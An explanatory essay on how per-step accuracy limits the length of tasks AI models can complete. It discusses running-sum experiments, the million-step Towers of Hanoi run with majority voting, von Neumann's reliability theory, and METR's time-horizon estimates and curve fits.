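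The "illusion" in the paper's title comes from charting scores on short tests, which level off even while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling. For a model's 50% length to double from 10 steps to 20, then to 40, 80 and 160, its step accuracy has to rise from 93.3% to 96.6%, 98.3%, 99.1% and 99.6%. The gains shrink from 3.3 percentage points to 0.4. Sinha and colleagues connect this to a finding by the research organization METR that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. If the formula held for those tasks, the failure rate per step would only have to halve every seven months, a gain of one nine every 23 months.

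Long tasks also reveal small differences in step accuracy. A model with 99.9% step accuracy finishes a thousand-step task 37% of the time, while one with 99.99% finishes it 90% of the time. About twenty runs of each model would usually show the difference. A tester would have to check only the final answers, though the models would still have to carry out every step.

### Two assumptions behind the formula

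Sinha and colleagues assume that step accuracy is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the whole task fail. They offer the formula as an illustration, and their own experiments show that step accuracy is not constant.

Self-correction would let a model finish longer tasks than the formula predicts. If a model catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only a tenth remain, which has the same effect as adding a nine to its step accuracy. Step accuracy that declines during a task would instead shorten the tasks it can finish. A real model may do both, so its record on single steps doesn't show whether the formula's prediction is too high or too low. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends that researchers use performance on a long task's separate stages to predict the result of the whole task, write the prediction down in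 advance, and compare it with complete runs.

The formula also needs an agreed definition of a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record may be a sign of mistakes. Researchers can set the number of steps in an artificial task.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step should be easy for a model. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total, without writing out any working. The task required no outside knowledge, because the dictionary was in the prompt, and no planning, because the researchers supplied the words in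 order.

They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 100 runs each. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that chance would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. A model needs an average step accuracy of only about 95.5% to have a 50% chance at turn 15, so Qwen3-32B's near-perfect first turn was a poor predictor of its accuracy on later turns.

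The researchers then tested the parts of the task separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. When they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, their accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

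Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B over 400-step tasks. At each step, the model copied a code, added two numbers, watched for codes it had seen before and increased a counter by one. It made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the model made counter errors in all 20 runs, but the text had no clear effect on its additions. A model's step accuracy can therefore vary widely between jobs that all look trivial, and harmless-looking text can change it.

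Larger models kept the running total correct for more turns, and the gains did not appear to diminish with size. This is a little surprising, since the smaller models already had the information the task required. The researchers suggest that a larger network may contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. They did not fit a scaling law, because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

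### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. One possible cause was that the context, the text a model is given when it answers, grew longer. Another was that the context contained more of the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run the two grow together, so Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the new addition, so a model that correctly added the next number to a wrong total still got credit.

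Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors to a history of the same length, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models learn to predict likely continuations of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when the earlier text contains good examples.

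Larger models were better at handling long tasks, but not at handling earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were close to perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in that history rose.

A model can also carry an old mistake forward. Serval changed the counter in one of Qwen3-8B's earlier answers to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, it returned to the right number within two steps. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark the steps that counted on from the wrong number as correct, but the final answer, which is what the user sees, would still be wrong.

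Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may weaken a model's tendency to continue a pattern. The experiment also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped them treat each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

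In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that reasoning solves the problem in general. They showed 11 reasoning models wrong attempts at a problem, asked them to check each attempt, and then had them solve the same problem. On ten hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong attempt cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%, and to 86% with two wrong attempts. Telling models that the attempt was wrong did not restore their accuracy. A running sum may be an easy case for a reasoning model, because the model can work out the new total without using its old answers. A model retrying a failed solution has more reason to reuse parts of it.

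Errors of this kind also appear in less artificial tasks. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of seven open models' wrong answers on a test repeated mistakes already in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, which could have other causes, and they acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

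They also tried two remedies. Asking models to recheck their previous total had mixed results, because the checking used up context and caused new mistakes. Showing models only the most recent turns worked better, but that is possible here only because the last total contains everything the model needs to continue.

### How far reasoning models get

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could total correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. The last column of the table shows the failure rate the formula implies when $s$ is 80%.

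| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied failures per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in implied step accuracy, yet GPT-5's list is 18 times as long. This is the clearest support for the paper's main argument. The exact lengths are less certain, because the researchers ran leading models only 20 to 50 times. If a model gets 40 out of 50 lists right, its true success rate could be from about 67% to 89%, and its failure rate per step could be from roughly half to almost twice the value in the table. The failure rates count only mistakes that the model did not correct in its working.

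Adding a list is also an unusual long task because the numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle learn to add them all in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working, but the models managed substantially longer chains when they did write it out.

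No running-sum results seem to have appeared for models released in 2026, but there are results from related tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) tests models without letting them write out their working, and finds that the best can reliably follow a chain of lookups for five or six links. That is close to the limit of about six steps that Sinha and colleagues found for direct answers in 2025, though the tasks are different. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which one event must set off the next. GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. Astra's scores fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, so the length a model can manage depends partly on the software it runs in.

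In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a longer chain in which every step matters. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. At 99% step accuracy, the formula predicts success 14% of the time. Of the 34 runs that produced a result, 21 (62%) were correct, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.75%. But another 71 runs with the same hosting company never produced a result, some because the researchers abandoned them during development. Counting all 105 runs, the success rate is 20% and the implied step accuracy is 99.2%.

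The failures were not independent. Seven long runs skipped the same eight of the procedure's 64 rounds, and no successful run did. The model also needed its earlier reasoning kept in context. Without it, most attempts failed within the first 24 calls. Qwen3 had kept a running sum accurately without its earlier reasoning, so a way of managing context that works for one task can cause failures in another.

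### A study of how agents degrade

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) looks for the same effects in a wider set of models and tasks. It covers 10,664 runs of nine models, which range from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters where the size is public. Three of the four tasks gave the model a sequence of operations, such as changes to account balances or edits to a short string. In the fourth, the model had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Programs checked every answer, which avoids the errors of human or AI graders.

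Step accuracy rose only weakly with model size (correlation 0.36). Within long runs, it fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Both results are in the same direction as those of Sinha and colleagues, but neither is strong evidence. The correlation is based on only six open models, so it could easily be chance. The models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old or small by 2026 standards.

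Mittal interprets the fall from 0.58 to 0.44 as a rising hazard rate, meaning that the further a model gets without a mistake, the more likely it is to make one at the next step. But average accuracy can also fall at a constant hazard rate if a step counts as wrong whenever its result is wrong, because one early mistake then makes the later steps wrong too. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each addition on its own, whether or not the total it started from was correct.

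The results for the hidden chain also fit the formula badly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight steps. If its step accuracy were constant, it would have succeeded about 75% of the time with sixteen, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. A smaller version of the model did better at sixteen steps than at four. All the success rates are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each combination of model and length. Mittal reports that, over all four tasks, the formula's curve fit best of three candidates in 28 of 36 cases, but this doesn't show that it fit well.

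A more basic problem is that the study's forecasts don't match its step accuracy. Mittal gives a mean step accuracy of 0.61 and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks. At that accuracy, the formula gives 2% for eight steps and practically zero for a hundred. The projections may be averages over models and tasks, some almost perfect and others almost always failing, but then a single figure for step accuracy is a poor guide to any of them.

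Mittal also found that shortening the context made performance decline faster with length, and warns companies against it. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite for running sums. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested condensing an agent's work history whenever it passed a set length. On six benchmarks of long tasks, leading commercial models did about as well as they did without condensing. The effect probably depends on whether the shortened context keeps the information that later steps need, and on how well the model uses it.

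### What a nine is worth and what it costs

The formula shows how much longer a task a model can finish with each added nine of reliability. It leaves out the computing power and engineering needed to gain that nine, so it can't show whether further investment has diminishing returns. Sinha and colleagues conclude only that continued investment "might be worth the cost".

The two questions are easy to confuse. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the same formula to work out how often a person must check an AI agent's work. If each stretch between checks should succeed 80% of the time, the person can wait 22 steps at 99% step accuracy and 223 at 99.9%. Liang then repeats Karpathy's claim that every nine takes roughly equal effort, and concludes that longer stretches take a lot of effort to achieve. But if the claim is true, each further nine makes the stretches about ten times as long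 for roughly the same effort, so their length grows much faster than the total effort. Liang is right that at any fixed step accuracy, a task twice as long needs twice as many checks.

Doubling the task length takes about 0.3 of a nine, so if each nine multiplies the computing power required by $c$, doubling the length multiplies it by $c^{0.3}$. At $c = 10$, task length grows in proportion to computing power. The game experiments give a rough range for $c$, although a nine there meant better odds against an opponent. Doubling the length would take 1.7 times the computing power with the factor of 6 found for Hex, 3.5 times with the 66 found for Connect Four, and 16 times with the 10,000 estimated for Stockfish 14. In the last two cases task length would grow more slowly than computing power, so returns would diminish even when measured by task length, as Sinha and colleagues prefer.

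Their experiments do not give a value of $c$ for language models. The models in a family differ in size, but the researchers did not calculate how much computing power each additional turn required. Reasoning, which produced the largest gains, also makes a model write many more tokens per answer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists as an open question whether reliability on them improves with scale at all.

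## The Towers of Hanoi experiment: reliability bought with repeated votes

A larger or better-trained model can raise step accuracy, and so can asking the same model several times at each step and choosing the answer by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small model used in this way completed 1,048,575 steps in a row without a mistake. The method is simple enough that we can calculate how many votes each additional nine of reliability requires, and when more votes stop helping.

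### The puzzle

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and twenty take 1,048,575.

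Language models that have to produce the whole solution themselves fail long before that. In *Lost in Context* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved the puzzle with five disks, but succeeded 82% of the time with seven, 16% with ten and 2% with twelve. If errors were independent, its results from seven disks to twelve would imply one error in every 430 to 1,050 moves, so its accuracy per move would have changed fairly little while its success rate collapsed. At one error in 1,000 moves, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about $10^{-456}$. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit procedure for the puzzle, and their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

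### One call per move

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, made a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the disks' current positions and a method for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting positions, which went into the next call. In the running-sum experiment, a growing record of earlier answers had lowered the model's accuracy. That could not happen here because no call included the history of the task.

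The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. For each move, a program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of faulty reasoning. About 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

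The system made every move correctly. A lead of three votes takes at least three calls per move, or 3.1 million calls in total. The shortest replies in the first round had 256 tokens, so the whole run probably produced at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper, but the company hosting it was less reliable. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake and needed only one call per move.

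### Why a lead of three is enough

Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ votes ahead. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it contains $w+k$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ votes ahead, and its probability is $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever the value of $w$. The right answer therefore wins with odds of $(p/(1-p))^k$ to 1, or with probability

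$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds that the winning answer is right by the same factor. If a single vote is right 99% of the time, that factor is 99, so each extra vote adds almost two nines of reliability.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong step | Average votes per step | Chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
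| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

With voting, each further nine takes the same number of extra votes, which fits Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work in engineering. In Hex, by contrast, each further nine multiplied the training compute by six. The number of extra votes depends on $p$, the probability that a single vote is correct. Each nine takes about half a vote if $p$ is 99%, 1.3 votes if it is 90%, and 28 votes if it is 60%. At 50%, voting doesn't help, and below 50% it makes the result worse.

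Assuming that all wrong votes go to a single wrong answer is pessimistic, because wrong answers usually differ from one another and split the vote. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging wrong answers into one can never help the right answer win a vote in which the most common answer wins.

### What longer tasks cost

A system needs one more nine of reliability at each step to have the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long. With voting, each added nine takes a fixed number of extra votes, so the number of votes per step grows as $\ln s$ for a task of $s$ steps, and the total grows as $s \ln s$. For a 95% chance of success with votes that are 99% accurate, a thousand steps require a lead of three votes, a million steps a lead of four, and a billion steps a lead of six. A billion-step task therefore takes about two million times as many votes as a thousand-step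 task, though it is only a million times as long. The votes on each step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Voting also reduces the value of a better model. Improving the accuracy of each vote from 99% to 99.9% only cuts the lead needed for the 20-disk puzzle from four to three, so the better model would be worth at most about 36% more per call.

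These low costs depend on keeping the steps small, because two votes count as agreeing only if their entire answers match. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct. Collecting three votes for the right answer would then take around 70,000 calls of 1,000 moves each.

### Von Neumann's machines with unreliable parts

The idea comes from von Neumann's (1952) lectures at the California Institute of Technology, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which appeared in print in 1956. He considered how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail, and treated error as "an essential part of the process" of designing one. A central component was the "majority organ", which passes on the signal that most of its inputs carry.

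In von Neumann's model, as Gács (1986) describes it, every component has a constant probability of failure, including the majority organs that count votes. A single final vote can therefore be no more reliable than the organ that counts it. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of lines and pass the bundle through "restoring organs", which bring stray lines back into agreement with the majority. In lecture slides on the work, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) say that enough redundancy drives the probability of error to zero. Meyerson and colleagues had an easier problem, because an ordinary program counted their votes and its failures were negligible.

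Von Neumann credited discussions he had in 1951 with two physicists, Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann recalls in a Web of Stories interview that they were studying units that worked correctly only slightly more than half the time, with von Neumann as a consultant. They connected many majority votes in a random pattern and tried to prove that reliability improved exponentially as they added units.

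*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) extends the calculation from votes to checks, such as running a program's tests. If a check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds that an answer is right go up ninefold when it passes. Each further independent check multiplies the odds again, so each added nine takes about one check. Checks also work when most of a model's answers are wrong, as long as it sometimes produces a right one.

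### Errors that votes cannot remove

All these calculations assume that votes are independent. Suppose instead that a model misreads one step in 10,000 in the same way every time, and that its votes on all other steps are independent and 99% accurate. It gets about one step in 4,950 wrong with a lead of two and one in 9,900 with a lead of three. No lead can bring the error rate below one in 10,000, or four nines of reliability per step. At that rate, the system has an even chance of completing about 6,900 steps without an error. The 20-disk puzzle would contain about 105 misread steps, so the system would have practically no chance of solving it.

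*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents such correlated errors with a hidden state that changes every voter's error rate at once. The size of the majority may then not reveal an error, because a step that the model always misreads produces a vote of three to none, just as an easy step does.

On a step that is merely difficult, though, more votes eventually help. If the model is right 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the wrong answer 23% of the time, but requiring a lead of twenty does so once in 3,300.

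Step 10,241 of the real run needed 18 votes, which would practically never happen if every vote had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In two of the replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model took the first number on a peg for its top disk and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Both replies proposed the same wrong move but wrote the resulting positions differently, so the program counted them as separate answers, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and extra votes drawn afterwards increased its lead.

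Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. By the rule of three, this is compatible with up to three systematically misread steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the whole puzzle, so the test could not show that the run would succeed. During the run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The excess was largest when a program tried to repair badly formatted replies, and discarding those replies reduced it. The run's perfect result is better evidence that no step was hopeless, but a single success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

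Correlated errors are much more common in some other tasks:

- *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how often open models from different developers make the same mistakes. If each model is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited majority vote would leave between 21% and 90% of a single model's errors. At best, that is a gain of two-thirds of a nine.
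- *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of individual people. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to errors for the worst-represented group.
- *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had models vote on whether mathematical proofs were correct. With a limit of 5% on correct proofs rejected, 16 votes from one model caught 41.4% of the wrong proofs in one test set, and 64 votes caught 39.7%.

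### More votes or longer thinking

Voting also improved accuracy only marginally in the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues tested whether redundant answers could match the redundant circuits they suspect in larger models. At each turn, they took a majority vote among parallel answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens as the model would have used to work step by step. Voting did not make the model as accurate as a larger model answering directly, and it fell even further short of step-by-step working.

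Two differences in the votes may explain why this seems to contradict the million-step result. In the running-sum task, every vote followed the same long history, which may have led the model to repeat the same mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also tested voting as a replacement for step-by-step working, so each vote was a direct answer. Meyerson and colleagues combined the two, and gpt-4.1-mini wrote out a short analysis before each move.

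*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a rule for choosing between parallel answers and longer thinking at an equal budget. Enough parallel answers do better if the error rate they all share is lower than the error rate that remains however long one model thinks. In the paper's plotted example, parallel answers do better when the correlation between errors is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

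### Tasks without a supplied plan

The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting. The prompt contained the plan, every step had one right answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could estimate $p$ with little computation before starting. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a model could carry out a known plan. They leave finding the plan to future work.

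Matching answers is harder in open-ended work, because two correct programs or good plans are rarely identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model to identify equivalent answers. But that model would also make mistakes, which brings back von Neumann's problem of unreliable vote-counting.

The researchers' first task without a supplied plan was multiplying large numbers. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the smallest pieces, and others voted on the proposed splits and solutions. With more votes, the system's accuracy rose to 100% on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers. This shows that voting can help with planning as well as execution, although multiplication has a single checkable answer and familiar ways to split it.

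Adding agents does not by itself make a system more reliable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that independent agents corrected none of one another's errors when nothing checked their work before the system combined it. Factual errors rose by 4.6% compared with a single agent. A coordinating agent that compared the others' reasoning removed some errors, but performance did not keep rising with the number of agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it peaked at seven agents and then fell.

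*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites the million-step run as an example of the design its theory favors, which uses small subtasks with cross-checking. But it calls the match "structural" because the theory does not model random votes. Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the run, or a run of similar length in which the model had to find the plan itself.

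## METR's time horizons: from 50% success to 99%

In the running-sum and Towers of Hanoi experiments, researchers supplied the plan and could count the steps. METR tests models on more varied tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take. It therefore measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

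Few people would delegate a task to an AI that fails half the time. METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success, but not for 99%. To estimate a 99% horizon from the 50% one, we need a theory of how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and theories that fit METR's data about equally well give widely different estimates.

### How METR fits the curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. It used estimates for the rest. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

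METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the task's length, the chance of success is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fit chooses two numbers for each model. The first, $h$, is the 50% horizon, because $\sigma(0)$ is one half. The second, $\beta$, is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

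$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is Elo's formula in another form. The model is a player with strength $h^\beta$, and the task is an opponent with strength $t^\beta$. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to this, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes and the 50% horizon was about 12 hours. This tenfold ratio implies a slope of only about 0.6, so Opus 4.6's success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer.

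A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task also has to be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour math problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each.

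### Horizons and doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after adding tasks to its suite of 170. The first four rows below come from that release. The last row is an estimate from March, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports with its confidence interval.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
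| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and since 2024, every 89 days. These rates depend on the tasks used to measure them, and on the old suite the figure for models since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the same progress look faster.

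On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. Its program had been penalizing steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

By May the suite was too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended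 ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### How firm the numbers are

Failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on the estimates. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record, but it also made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

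Using other reasonable curves changes Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. A fit with one slope for all models predicted best. The horizons METR reports for that fit imply a slope of about 0.84.

A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon as much as the choice of curve does. Excluding the public tasks, which make up 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference comes from five machine-learning tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

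The human times are uncertain as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of staff estimates are within a factor of four. People have timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of this effect.

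METR's estimates of growth rates are more reliable than its estimates of horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all off by the same factor, as large as the usual difference between two people, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the trend would hardly change. But an error that grew with task length could change the trend, and one possible cause is that METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks.

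A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress depending on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted results from 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the single-slope fit did, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

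Their finding also weakens the case for gaining reliability by giving a model shorter tasks. If difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a model that fails too many half-hour tasks will fail nearly as many two-minute ones. The simple curves that follow all assume that the same rule relates task length to success at every length.

### Three curves for higher reliability

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord, a philosopher, borrowed it from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Suppose a model has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of human work that a task requires. Success then decays with length as radioactive atoms decay with time, and the 50% horizon $h$ is the half-life:

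$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the running-sum formula with minutes in place of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate $p$ is $h\log_2(1/p)$. The 80%, 90% and 99% horizons are therefore about 1/3, 1/7 and 1/70 of $h$.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon,

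$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The shape, $k$, is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it rises, and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. The shape changed little as models improved, and almost all the progress came from lowering the whole hazard curve.

The analysis changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he concludes that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Agents succeed more often than he had predicted on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

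The table shows each horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon. METR's curve has the common slope of 0.84.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Falling hazard ($k$ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/14 | 1/23 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/240 | 1/1,160 |
| 99.9% | 1/690 | 1/3,700 | 1/54,000 |

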